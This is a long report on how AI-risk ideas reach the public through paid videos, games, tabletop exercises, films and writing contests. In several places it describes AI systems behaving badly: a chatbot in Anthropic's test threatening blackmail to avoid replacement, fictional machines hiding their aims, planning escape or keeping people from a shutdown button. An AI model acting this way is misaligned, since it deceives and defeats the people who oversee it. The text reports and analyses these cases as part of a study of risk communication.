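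The clearest evidence for paying established creators comes from ControlAI, a British AI safety non-profit. The videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Even a superb short drama might have reached very few people on ControlAI's own channel.

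A host didn't have to agree with the message to bring it to an audience. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, said he leaned toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us," though he took the other views seriously.

Creators can also revise a video after it fails. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made one about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. When the video flopped, Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder," based on a detail he found deep in Anthropic's paper, and it reached 10 million views. A television producer can't test a premise as easily. The title change also shows how a funder that judges videos by their views might reward the most frightening title.

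Some filmmakers argue that documentaries are now needed more than fiction. Who Let The Docs Out, a non-profit run by filmmakers, started the Automation & Humanity Documentary Fund because it thought AI safety had "failed to recruit top storytellers." In its call for applications, *AI SAFETY*, it said that fiction films about AI were everywhere but emotionally powerful documentaries about the real technology were rare. In spring 2026, the fund offered research grants of $8,000 for travel, archive work or early shooting, so that filmmakers could find out whether they had a story before full production.

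In 2019, Habryka had argued nearly the reverse of the documentary makers' view, saying that writing about existential risk leaned too heavily toward nonfiction. Both could be right, because he meant the movement's own essays and papers and they meant what people watch. But more documentaries would not address the complaint that Hollywood's fictional machines give audiences the wrong idea of the danger.

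Price probably explains much of the preference for video. An hour of American television drama usually costs several million dollars. Even at $3 million, one episode would cost as much as 43 contests with the prize money of Superintelligence Imagined, or two and a half years of the accelerator at its planned rate. FLI's recommended grant of $250,000 to Romain Vakilitabar's project to engage storytellers is more than the prize money from both contests combined, but it would pay for about five minutes of that episode.

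Dixon-Luinenburg's $20,000 for three months is a rough guide to what a funder might pay someone to develop a script. A funder could support dozens of writers for the price of one hour of television. It would then have to wait, perhaps for years, to learn whether any studio wanted to film their scripts, while a paid YouTuber can reach a million people within weeks.

The two kinds of work are also becoming harder to tell apart. Spartz has moved from industry news toward narrative videos, some of which describe ways superhuman AI could take over the world, because he thinks stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion." In September 2026, FLI told applicants to its accelerator that it was prioritizing videos and other content on three topics. One was how people might lose control of advanced AI and what that could look like.

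## Games that teach AI risk through their rules

A game can let players take part in a race to build advanced AI and lose, rather than just explain why such a race might end badly, as a video would. Ian Bogost, a game designer and scholar, uses the term *procedural rhetoric* for arguments made through rules. Players find out how the designer thinks some part of the world works by learning which actions the game rewards and punishes. Because they have to deal with the rules to win, they can't skip this kind of argument the way they can skip dialogue.

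PBS's *Can Games Change How We Think About Science?* describes a small game in which each player controls the speed of one car on a circular road by pressing a key. Within about a second, the cars start bumping into each other. The designer wants players to conclude that human drivers cause traffic jams and that self-driving cars would avoid them. The lesson is persuasive because the players have just caused the crashes themselves. But a single key is a much worse control than a pair of pedals, so the game would make almost anyone look like a bad driver.

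### A shared risk counter in Civilization V

In January 2018, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released a mod about superintelligence for *Civilization V*, a strategy game in which each player leads a nation from ancient to modern times. A mod is a set of changes that players can add to a game they already own, so CSER didn't have to persuade a commercial studio to make a game. The developer Shai Shapira built the mod, and Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, managed the project.

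A player can normally win *Civilization V* through science by launching a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* describes how the mod replaces the spaceship with a safe superintelligence. Players build research centers to earn AI research points, and the first to collect enough gets the superintelligence and wins. But every research center on the map also raises a single AI risk counter. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence takes over and everybody loses, including players who never built a center.

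Players can slow the counter by building safety centers, though they learn how to research AI long before they learn how to make it safe. They can also negotiate AI treaties with other civilizations, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Civilization V video game mod superintelligent AI*. Military AI strengthens an army but adds a lot to the counter.

Suppose for simplicity that each center adds one point per turn. With 20 centers, the counter reaches 800 after 40 turns. A player who owns four of them and gives up all four delays the disaster by only ten turns and drops out of the race. If she builds four more instead, she doubles her own research and brings the disaster forward by less than seven turns. Only the owner benefits from a center, but every player shares the risk. Many AI safety researchers think AI companies face the same problem, because each has a reason to speed up even if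 all of them would be safer going slowly.

Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer didn't feel this pressure, even though he already believed that superintelligence was one of the greatest threats to humanity. He was playing at a fairly easy setting and was so far ahead that he could wait for safety centers before building much else. He wasn't tempted by military AI either. A player could conclude from a game like his that the leader has time to be patient, which is a much more comforting lesson than the one CSER intended. He thought a closer contest would have made the choice interesting, so players can draw different conclusions from the same rules at different difficulty settings.

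He also objected to the counter itself. Much of the real danger, he argued, comes from not knowing when an AI system could take over, but the mod tells players exactly how close a takeover is. He admitted that a long game wouldn't be much fun if it ended suddenly at an unknowable point. The mod's in-game encyclopedia explains the reasons for worrying about AI, but he found those entries only after he had finished.

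Mike Cook, who built a game-designing AI called Angelina, made the opposite criticism of the mod. In a blog post quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), he wrote that the rogue AI "will always happen unless players avert it". The mod has no future in which superintelligence turns out to be harmless. Players prevent the disaster by funding safety labs, which Cook assumed were modeled on CSER. He thought players would take the message more seriously with Cambridge's name attached than if it came from a hobbyist.

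A hidden limit, set at random and absent from some games, would largely address both complaints. Players would have to decide how much to invest in safety without knowing how much they needed, or whether they needed any. It would also make the game more frustrating, which is a serious drawback for a project meant to reach people who play for fun.

The mod also inherits rules that CSER didn't write. One MetaFilter commenter complained that every nation in *Civilization* has to follow the same sequence of inventions, and another that nations can't lose a technology, even if their cities are destroyed. *Cultural Success in Civ V* makes a related argument, that players work to recreate modern states and ways of life. By the time players of the mod are supposed to slow down, they have spent hours learning that more technology is better.

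Avin meant the mod partly as outreach. He also said, in MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat*, that CSER wanted to test its own understanding of the risk in a simulated world and see how players responded. A closed group of testers gave mixed responses. The press coverage spread the idea in a form that AI safety organizations usually complain about. Gizmodo wrote that the mod turned the game into "a race to stop Skynet."

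### Making paperclips

A few months earlier, Frank Lantz, then director of New York University's Game Center, had released *Universal Paperclips*, a more popular game about superintelligence. No safety group commissioned it. Lantz started making it to teach himself JavaScript, a programming language for web pages, and says he then became obsessed with the game.

He took the premise from a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written about superintelligence in a 2003 paper. In the thought experiment, a superintelligent machine whose goal is making paperclips turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) reports that Bostrom wanted to stop people from picturing such a machine as a particularly clever math nerd. An AI with common sense would ask how many paperclips its owner wanted, but one that didn't know to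 ask might never stop (TechYes, 2017).

The player begins with a nearly blank web page and a button that makes one paperclip. Selling paperclips pays for upgrades that make more of them, until the game runs almost by itself. The player is the AI and keeps its human supervisors happy with increasingly large gifts of money. One marketing upgrade releases HypnoDrones, which put the whole world under the AI's control. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes them as advertising by a method the game never reveals. Self-copying space probes come next, and the game ends when the player has used up the universe.

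*Universal Paperclips* shows misalignment from the AI's point of view. The player wants the number of paperclips to go up because the game rewards nothing else, so she treats the end of humanity as one more upgrade. There is no villain, and she never has to decide to harm anyone. The *Civilization* mod focuses instead on why people might build a dangerous system too quickly, and barely covers why the system would try to destroy them.

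Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* covered the game's rapid spread, and its reporter admitted to being addicted. The game was free and ran in a browser, so anyone with the link could start playing within seconds. CSER's players needed a copy of *Civilization V* and several hours of play before AI came into the story. Lantz also chose to make a clicker, a type of game people find hard to stop playing, and the compulsion helped make his point. An AI safety organization would have found it hard to commission a game like this, because it works partly by leaving its point unexplained.

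The game also reached at least one filmmaker. Alberto Roldán found it through a link on Facebook, contacted Lantz about a feature film and wrote most of a draft script. He added people to the story, including rich technology executives who don't want to question what made them rich.

But *Universal Paperclips* is no fairer to skeptics than the mod, because it has no safety research and nobody can win by making fewer paperclips. Players may also decide that only an idiot would give a machine that goal. A tabletop game that grew out of AI Safety Camp, a research program, deals with this objection by giving its AI a goal that sounds kind. The players act as an AI that scores points for expressions of human happiness, and must work out how to get as many as possible.

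### Role-play for people who work on AI

Other designers aim for a smaller audience of people who might one day make decisions about AI. The best documented of these games is Intelligence Rising, which began as free-form role-play in 2017 and got fixed rules in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) discusses 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

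Four teams usually play as two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. On each turn, a team decides how to divide its AI research and chooses two other actions, which can be almost anything from a treaty to a cyberattack. With only two actions, teams have to ignore some problems. They commit to their choices before they know what the other teams are doing, and can keep those choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes with dice. Each team has its own way to win, but everyone can also lose.

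Most games had 8 to 12 players. The organizers list four games for AI companies, seven for think tanks or non-profits, seven for university courses and five at effective altruism conferences. They have no category for government bodies, though officials may have played in other groups. At least 39 of the 43 games included AI experts, so the exercise mainly gave people who already knew the subject a new way to think about it.

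The three facilitators say the same patterns recurred across games. Companies assured governments that they cared about safety and then often neglected it in private. Teams repeatedly stole each other's AI models, and players who had ignored security learned near the end that their lead was worthless. The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, and agreements to pause often prevented a catastrophe.

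The games also made the facilitators much more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They believe that playing can greatly change participants' views, but this is an impression from talking to players during and just after games. They said a separate team was studying the question with surveys and interviews.

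Their conclusions about how an AI race would go deserve a lot of caution, as they acknowledge. The same three people helped design the game, decided what happened in it and interpreted the results. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Almost every game had a player who championed safety, which they suspect could reflect that player's own opinions. They also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality so that players would consider the possibility, though events since then have made that pace look surprisingly accurate.

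The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, runs a similar exercise to accompany its *AI 2027* scenario, and offers on its *About Us* page to let other people run it too. A set of teaching notes, also titled *AI 2027*, says roughly 25 tabletop exercises helped shape the scenario. A SHRM directory entry says the exercise has had more than 200 participants, including experts and policymakers.

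*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes one version of the game. Play begins in January 2028, when an American company has built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Participants play the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, and the press and public.

Someone also plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls having that role in a session where each 30-minute round represented a few months. His character kept getting more capable, but he still had to come up with its plans himself, so they were probably worse than a superintelligence's. An exercise like this can therefore be more convincing about how people would argue over whether to trust an AI than about what the AI would do.

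A game's starting assumptions can also largely determine its outcome. A participant who played two variants reported that humans won easily when the American government was competent and very worried about AI, because it led an international pause. When the Chinese government was the competent and worried one instead, the AI systems won easily. Facilitators could learn from this comparison how much influence each country has, but only if they had represented that influence correctly in the game.

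Players can still surprise the organizers. In one session, all the AI systems had goals their makers didn't intend, yet they refused to build smarter successors because they didn't think they could control those successors. *Universal Paperclips* couldn't have produced that story, because its player has nobody to negotiate with and can't choose a goal.

### Two games from FLI's contest

FLI asked for video games in its 2024 contest on superintelligence and gave two of them honorable mentions. *Ctrl+Cmd*, by the Philippine team Seven Sardines, puts the player in charge of a technology company. She chooses AI projects, tries to balance them against their effects on society, and has to reach a goal before her term ends.

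Justin, one of the judges, enjoyed the game and found the interface easy to use. But he couldn't understand how it calculated its "benefit to humanity" scores, because nearly every advance in technology seemed to make society worse off. In comments published by the Future of Life Institute, he said this left him "confused about the causal relationship between risks and harms." That's a serious problem for a game of this kind, because players who can't see why a project hurts people learn only that the designers think it does. Another judge, Beatrice, called the game an ambitious prototype but worried that it took too long and would put off people who don't usually play games.

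*This Is Not A Game*, by the Dutch writer Jurgen Gravestein, is a quiz with retro graphics about the myths, hopes and risks of superintelligence. The judges liked that players who get a question wrong can continue from the same place, although one wanted more explanation after correct answers. The quiz is accurate and easy to use, but its rules don't convey anything about AI and would work equally well for a quiz on another subject.

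### Arguing with the rules

All of these designers could decide in advance what players would conclude. A common defense is that players can see the rules and dispute them, as Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer did with the limit of 800 and Justin did with the scores. The mod displays its most questionable assumption on a counter, whereas Paul Scharre had to work out the assumptions behind *Slaughterbots* before he could attack them.

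But a reviewer and a contest judge have been asked to look for faults. Even an expert player can mistake a game's rule for evidence about the real world. Alan Emrich, who co-wrote a strategy guide to the original *Civilization*, defended supply-side economics on the grounds that cutting taxes early helps players win the game. It helps because a new civilization has nothing to maintain, unlike the United States.

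The defense is weakest for Intelligence Rising, whose players are the most influential. Its facilitators resolve secret actions in private and use their own judgment to decide matters as important as whether an advanced AI system is safe. A player can argue with the facilitator afterwards but has no rule to cite.

Researchers can do better by changing a rule and seeing whether people behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race of at least five rounds in which participants move forward one step each time they choose safe development and one and a half steps each time they choose unsafe development. Each unsafe choice also raises the participant's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum that the researchers varied between groups.

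Participants' choices depended on how they had started, what their opponent did and whether they were afraid of falling behind. The researchers concluded that a race can push people into unsafe choices even if they don't especially like risk. This supports part of what the *Civilization* mod and Intelligence Rising try to teach, and it is better evidence than the games provide because the experiment specified the payoffs but left the choices to the participants. However, a setback in the experiment hit only the person who took the risk, while in CSER's mod it hits everyone. The experiment therefore can't show how people would behave if their unsafe choices also endangered the other players.

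## Why realistic misalignment is hard to dramatize

*Universal Paperclips* hardly needs characters, because the player provides the AI's motive and does the damage. A film or novel about the same AI needs people an audience can follow, and they need something to do. Finding them something to do gets harder the more closely the AI resembles the kind that safety researchers worry about.

People who ask for realistic stories usually want the machine FLI describes, one that is dangerously competent but neither hateful nor newly conscious. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind *Slaughterbots*, gives an example in NZ Herald's *Artificial intelligence*. Someone might ask a machine to stop the oceans from turning acidic, and it might use a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere to do so, suffocating everyone.

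Many AI safety researchers would add that a modern system gets its goals from training, so those goals can differ from what its makers intended even if nobody gives a bad order. The system may also hide its goals. If it can predict that its makers would correct it or switch it off, it has a reason to behave well while it is weak and stop behaving well once they can no longer do either. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who came up with the paperclip machine, called this change in behavior a *treacherous turn*.

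People have asked for stories like this on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. One forum user suggested countering *The Terminator* with very realistic fiction about the worst AI threats. A LessWrong commenter thought that asteroid films had probably made people more receptive to the danger of asteroids, and that misaligned AI might need a film too.

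*Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes* was written by someone who was sympathetic to the case for worrying about AI but struggled to picture a catastrophe, as did their colleagues, friends and family. The post asked for examples of about 500 words, each explaining what the AI was for, why people had thought it worth releasing and how its goals had gone wrong. It also asked that the AI be powerful but somewhat limited, so that skeptics would find the example more believable.

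That last request is awkward, because AI safety organizations are most afraid of a system without those limits. *Effective persuasion for AI alignment risk* argues that a machine takeover is so alien to ordinary experience that listeners treat it as an extraordinary claim and want extraordinary evidence. The post says that explaining how a paperclip machine could destroy the world is correct, but warns that it may damage the speaker's credibility with powerful people. A writer may therefore have to choose between a machine that doubtful viewers will believe in and the one that researchers fear.

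### An opponent nobody can beat

A film director once asked Russell to consult on a movie and complained of too much doom and gloom, according to the NZ Herald. Russell and Bouée (2020) made a similar complaint in *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?*, writing that people had said a lot about painful transitions but paid less attention to working toward a good outcome. They were promoting a short-film competition about economies in which machines do most of today's work.

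In Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell says he often hears from people planning films about superintelligence. They want him to explain how the humans in their stories could outwit a machine that threatens to take over the world. He tells them he can't help, because a machine that people could outwit wouldn't really be superintelligent.

*2001: A Space Odyssey* avoids this problem by making HAL only moderately clever. HAL locks the astronaut Dave Bowman out of the ship, but Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes the computer's memory by hand. Russell points out that a superintelligent HAL would have killed the crew easily, ending the movie.

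In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the machine wins. The United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles to prevent war. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart and decides that it can best keep the peace by ruling the world. Its designer, Charles Forbin, pretends that a colleague is his lover so that they can plot in the one room where Colossus has agreed not to watch them, while technicians try to disable the missiles. Colossus has known about the sabotage from the start and sets off warheads in their silos, and the film ends with Forbin defiant and helpless.

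*Colossus* is still exciting, because viewers only need to see a plan and want it to work, even if they doubt Forbin will win. Its machine also fits much of the realists' description, since it hates nobody and does what its makers asked in a way they never wanted. But Colossus doesn't have to hide its aims while it is weak, because it gets the missiles on its first day. It announces its demands as a tyrant would, which gives the other characters something to defy.

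The *AI 2027* scenario, which forecasters wrote as a history of the next few years, places its main decision before AI systems become unbeatable. A fictional company called OpenBrain finds evidence that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee then has to choose between restricting the system and using it to stay ahead of China. A screenwriter could dramatize that meeting because the people in it still have power and good reasons to disagree. But the plot depends on OpenBrain catching Agent-4 in time, and it would not have caught a system that was better at deception.

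### A killer without malice, and nothing to film

Writing a villain without malice is easier than the complaints about Hollywood suggest. In *2001*, HAL kills four of the five astronauts because it considers them a threat to the mission, and it stays polite throughout. *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment*, published on LessWrong, groups the film with *Ex Machina* and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*. In all three, people give an AI a harmless or even beneficial task, but its aims differ from theirs in some important way. The article also notes that fictional machines usually try to take over the world as a means to another goal.

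Ava in *Ex Machina* comes close to a treacherous turn. She charms Caleb while she is locked up and needs his help, then leaves him trapped once she no longer needs him. Nobody has to explain the idea, because viewers have been taken in along with Caleb. The deception works because Ava has a face and seems to like him. It would be much harder to fool a cinema audience with a system that runs a power grid.

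A LessWrong commenter sketched a scene that works without giving the machine a face. The machine runs a factory and can be shut down with a button on the wall. Its designers programmed it to turn off when someone presses the button, but forgot to program it to let people reach the button, so it keeps them away and continues its job. The scene is simple to film and contains a real conflict, but the commenter still wanted a character to tell the others, and the audience, that the machine isn't rebelling.

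The scene also depends on the machine having something physical to guard. A system that copies itself to a rented server or quietly buys computing power leaves almost nothing to film. *Dead Reckoning* deals with this by giving its AI a human henchman and sending everyone after a metal key, which makes for good chases but means the heroes can win by getting the key. In *2001*, HAL can't hear two astronauts discussing whether to disconnect it, so it reads their lips through a window, which Stanley Kubrick shows with just a shot of their moving mouths.

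Prose writers have an advantage because a narrator can say what the machine is doing. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, follows a system that grows dangerous while a researcher's experiment runs unattended, then escapes onto the internet and spreads. Gwern links the steps to real machine learning research, so readers can check whether a given trick is possible. But the story is hard to follow for anyone who doesn't know the field, and the researcher matters little after the opening.

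Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a more accessible story in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic runs its new system, Sable, on hard mathematics problems. Sable does much of its thinking in a form its makers can't read, and it uses the opportunity to plan its escape. The narrator translates Sable's thoughts for the reader. A film would need a voice-over to do this, or a scientist who looks at a screen and guesses what Sable is thinking.

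### *Writing Doom*

Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024), which won the grand prize in the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence contest, is about these difficulties. A team of television writers is working on a drama set 20 years in the future. An executive has heard that artificial superintelligence might have arrived by then, so the writers have to make it the villain of the next season. A newcomer to the team has a PhD in machine learning and writes fan fiction. Shepherd joked on the institute's podcast that the character is definitely not based on Yudkowsky.

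Early in the film, one character complains that a superintelligence won't work as a villain because it would be too easy to defeat, and another interrupts to say that it would be impossible to defeat. Shepherd assumed that most viewers would start out agreeing with the first character, thinking that somebody would just turn the machine off. The story is built around this argument, and the writers keep stopping to ask what their heroes are supposed to be doing.

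She kept the action in one room partly because the contest left her little time, but also because she thought a big action scene would remind people of *The Terminator*, and that anyone who talks about the end of the world already risks sounding a little crazy. Her own fear of AI came from watching clever people follow an argument and realize that they couldn't see a way out, not from any spectacle. A podcast interview with Yudkowsky frightened her because he was frightened. An actor can show that kind of fear in an ordinary office, even if the audience can't see what causes it.

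To prepare, Shepherd rewatched *12 Angry Men*, in which a single juror doubts that the accused is guilty and the others come to question their own prejudices. The comparison is useful, but it makes her newcomer's case look stronger than it is. The jurors can examine a knife and ask whether a witness could have seen what she claimed, while Shepherd's writers have only analogies. Anyone who has seen the film will also expect the lone dissenter to be right.

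The head writer is the newcomer's main opponent, and Shepherd calls the other three writers the battleground between them. She gave the three different ages and interests so that viewers would hear their own objections from someone they could relate to, and she gave each some knowledge that would help with the argument. One of them, who loves music, has already thought about how odd it is that people value music for its own sake when it does little obvious good for their survival. That helps him see how a machine could end up valuing something its makers never intended, before the others do.

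Some of the objections were Shepherd's own. She had read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2018 and thought she understood the subject. Then she had a character say that people could just turn the machine off, and realized she wasn't sure why they couldn't. Whenever she got stuck like this, she let a character voice her doubt, then read until she could write the reply. This probably makes the skeptics less like straw men.

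But nobody in the room can challenge the newcomer on technical grounds. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked whether Shepherd had considered adding a second machine learning expert who was a skeptic. She saw comic potential in two experts baffling everyone else, but she thought plenty of people were already saying that AI was fine, and that she had to choose a direction to explore her idea. The newcomer does admit that the arguments are fuzzy, a line Shepherd included because an adviser told her to.

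Much of the film's humor comes from differences between generations. Shepherd used the humor to keep the film from feeling like a lecture. When she had tried to talk to friends and family about AI, they had listened politely and then asked what she wanted for lunch. She wanted the film to be worth watching even for people who still had no interest in AI when it ended.

With the chess comparison, a writer can answer in one line the viewers who demand to know exactly how a superintelligence would win. Someone who plays Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, knows that she will lose, but she can't say which moves will beat her. If she could predict them, she could stop them. Shepherd says she stole the comparison, perhaps from a TED talk by Yudkowsky. A skeptic would first dispute its assumption that the real world resembles a chess game, where both players have the same pieces and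 nothing is left to chance.

Shepherd wrote her first draft in a rush and sent it to a friend who is an AI safety researcher. He marked a lot of corrections and approved it, which she took to mean that the whole field would consider the script accurate. About a week before the shoot, she asked a second person to check it. This reader liked the script but told her it had missed the main point, the treacherous turn, and that the rest was interesting but not worrying without it.

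In an analogy that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra popularized in 2021, a small child inherits a billion-dollar company and has to interview adults to run it. An honest manager and a thief will both give the answers the child hopes to hear, so the interviews reveal very little. By the time the child finds out who the thief is, the thief controls the company. People testing an AI system that understands it is being tested would have the same problem.

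Shepherd says this speech is more "shoehorned" into the script than the rest. Elsewhere, she tried to have the newcomer introduce an idea and the other writers extend it and argue about it. This speech, a late addition, is one of the film's longer monologues. Lack of time explains some of this, but the idea is also hard to act out. A machine that is waiting for its chance behaves exactly like one that works properly, so the characters have nothing to react to and somebody has to tell them why they should worry.

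Shepherd's advisers also disagreed with each other. The second reader questioned lines the first had praised, and objected to a sentence she had copied from FLI's own contest page. She kept the sentence and told him to take it up with FLI. She thinks the first reader had in mind the older ideas in Bostrom's 2014 book, and the second had in mind today's chatbots. An organization that asks writers for a realistic story should therefore expect them to ask whose idea of realism it means.

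Some of the proposed corrections made the dialogue sound like a philosophy paper. One adviser doubted that a character should say ChatGPT wants to be helpful, since "wants" may be the wrong word for what a chatbot does. Shepherd kept the line because people talk like that. She was willing to let a character be slightly wrong for a joke as long as viewers understood the basic idea.

### Nobody left at the end

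A reply to *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes* rejected the whole exercise, arguing that most of the ways humanity could be destroyed probably don't make a clear or intelligible story. It quoted Bostrom on *good-story bias*, people's tendency to overestimate the chance of whatever makes a good plot because they get much of their idea of the future from films and novels. In the same passage, from a 2002 paper, Bostrom asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct without warning.

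Some popular films do end with everyone dying, from nuclear explosions in *Dr. Strangelove* and a comet in *Don't Look Up*. But the characters in *Don't Look Up* have about six months' notice, and the film is about how they waste it. A machine that hides its aims gives no notice, so people in an accurate story might go about their normal lives until they die.

*AI 2027* handles this with two endings. If the committee keeps using Agent-4, the AI's successors help people through several prosperous years and then kill them with biological weapons. If the committee slows down, humans survive, though a small group ends up with enormous power. The second ending gives the decision some suspense, because readers can see what a different vote would have changed. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares end Sable's story in extinction and spend the remaining chapters on how to prevent it, so the hope comes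 from the argument rather than the plot. FLI does something similar when it puts a petition at the end of a film.

Audiences also struggle to care about eight billion victims at once. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* says that stories about individuals tend to move people more than stories about large groups, and that this is a particular problem for existential risks, which could affect billions of people but haven't happened yet. The post's own experiment is weak support. It reports that participants found AI stories with identifiable victims *less* vivid than stories about groups, and says this agrees with the earlier research, but as written the result contradicts that research. Screenwriters hardly need the experiment, though, since almost every disaster film already follows one family.

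Even people who take extinction seriously struggle to feel afraid of it. Russell told the NZ Herald that his worry about his children's future with AI isn't a visceral fear and feels more like climate change. Shepherd did feel visceral fear after hearing Yudkowsky, but it lasted only a couple of days. Viewers can grasp the threat in *Slaughterbots* without any reasoning, because they see a small drone fly at someone's head. Shepherd told the Future of Life Institute that the film had made her much more scared of autonomous weapons because it made them real to her.

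### Whether accuracy is the right demand

Nina Beguš, who studies fiction about AI, told Scientific American that fiction is "not obliged to mirror actual technological developments" and can be a public space for experiment and reflection. But she also asks for stories that consider machines for what they are.

The people who ask for realism already rely heavily on metaphor. Russell uses King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food and family. He also compares a misaligned AI to a corporate tax lawyer. Governments have been writing tax laws for 6,000 years, he told Aventine, and clever people who don't want to pay still find ways around them. He argues that building a machine that wants to pay its taxes would be safer than continuing to add rules for it to evade. A playwright could dramatize that comparison without putting a computer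 on stage.

A metaphor can explain in a few seconds how the harm would happen, but each one leaves something out. The Midas story shows the danger of getting exactly what one asked for, but it doesn't cover a machine that hides its aims. The analogy of a child hiring someone to run a company does cover hidden aims, but it assumes that some of the applicants are thieves, and skeptics doubt that training would produce the equivalent of a thief. Accurate technical detail wouldn't settle that dispute, because a screenwriter who gets every server and password right still has to guess what matters most, which is what a superintelligence would try to do.

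The journalist Timothy B. Lee criticizes predictions of AI doom for resembling Hollywood plots. *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* includes a reader's summary of his argument, which examines the devices science fiction writers use to make a story coherent and asks how well they fit real machine learning. Bostrom's good-story bias lends this argument some support. If people overrate dangers that make good plots, viewers who find a film about misalignment gripping and plausible should be slightly more suspicious of their own reaction. That doesn't show the danger is imaginary, but it is uncomfortable for an organization that has just paid for the film.

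For a writer who does want to convey the danger, Shepherd's compromise seems about right. A story has to be accurate about why the machine does harm and why people can't easily stop it, because a viewer who gets those wrong has misunderstood the warning. It can be inaccurate about almost everything else. *Colossus* explains misalignment better than many films with more believable hardware, even though its computer is the size of a mountain.

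Real AI systems have made the first act easier to write. In the Anthropic experiment that Drew Spartz turned into a hit video, testers gave the company's chatbot access to emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The chatbot threatened to expose him. A screenwriter can now start with a secret, a motive and a machine without malice, and doesn't have to invent the technology.

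Real incidents don't make the later acts any easier to write. In every reported incident, somebody caught the system and people survived, but the story AI safety researchers most want told is about a system that nobody catches. Real cases may even encourage viewers to think that engineers will always notice in time. The blackmail plot also owes some of its drama to Anthropic's testers, who made up the engineer and his affair.

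## Contests for hopeful AI futures

A writer who wants to show advanced AI turning out well has to explain why people never built a dangerous system or how they kept it under control. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked the public for detailed explanations and offered up to $100,000 for the best ones.

The contest used worldbuilding, the design of a coherent imagined world. Anthony Aguirre used *Star Wars* as an example in the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In the *Star Wars* world, the Force exists, faster-than-light travel is easy, and building an AI much cleverer than a person is apparently very hard. These rules hold from film to film, so viewers would be surprised if something from *Star Trek* appeared in one.

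A plot writer takes particular people through a series of events and can leave out whatever doesn't affect them. A worldbuilder decides what is true for everyone, such as who governs, how people get medicine and what happened 20 years ago. Several writers could then set quite different stories in the same world.

Unlike forecasters, who try to say what will probably happen, entrants in FLI's worldbuilding contest could choose an unlikely future as long as it was believable and internally consistent.

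Aguirre thinks the method works because it forces people to be concrete. It is easy to say that the future will have self-driving cars, but someone writing about a passenger who has been out drinking must also decide who owns the car and whether it spies on him. Aguirre said that 40 or 50 people built a world together at an FLI meeting in 2019 and came up with AI assistants that must act only in their user's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. He credits the exercise with two published papers and doubts FLI would have had the idea otherwise. The law professor Jack Balkin had already argued that technology companies should owe their users a similar duty.

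### The rules for 2045

The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* gave all entrants the same starting conditions:

- It is 2045, and people have had artificial general intelligence (AGI) for five years or more.
- Technology is improving quickly, and AI is changing one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China maintain an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising.
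- Countries have avoided major wars, and no other disaster has struck the whole planet.
- Society is no dystopia, and its prospects are good.

The organizers took AGI to mean AI that is at least as good as a person at every task. They chose 2045 because most people now alive could expect to see it.

Each entry had four parts. Entrants wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic for every year. They also wrote two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045. Finally, they answered 14 questions about their world and made a non-text work, such as a picture, video or piece of music.

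The first question asked how people had kept AGI safe and controlled, "at least so far." This is roughly what researchers call the *alignment* problem. Entrants had to answer in fewer than 250 words, the same limit as for a question about how people find fulfillment. They had up to 500 words to explain who makes national decisions. They could say more about safety in the timeline and stories, but nothing in the format indicated that this question was harder than the others.

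The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 144 teams in its contest, with 352 people from 44 countries. Judges chose 20 finalists, and the public could comment on the finalists' worlds before the judges ranked them. The advertised prizes were $20,000 for first place, two of $10,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000, plus up to five of $2,000 at the judges' discretion. These add up to $70,000, but FLI also promised larger prizes to larger teams, which presumably explains the rest of the $100,000 prize pool. A team of five would get double, so the five-person third-place team that included the Bristol students Namgyal and Hanschke should have shared $4,000.

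### How the winning worlds kept AI under control

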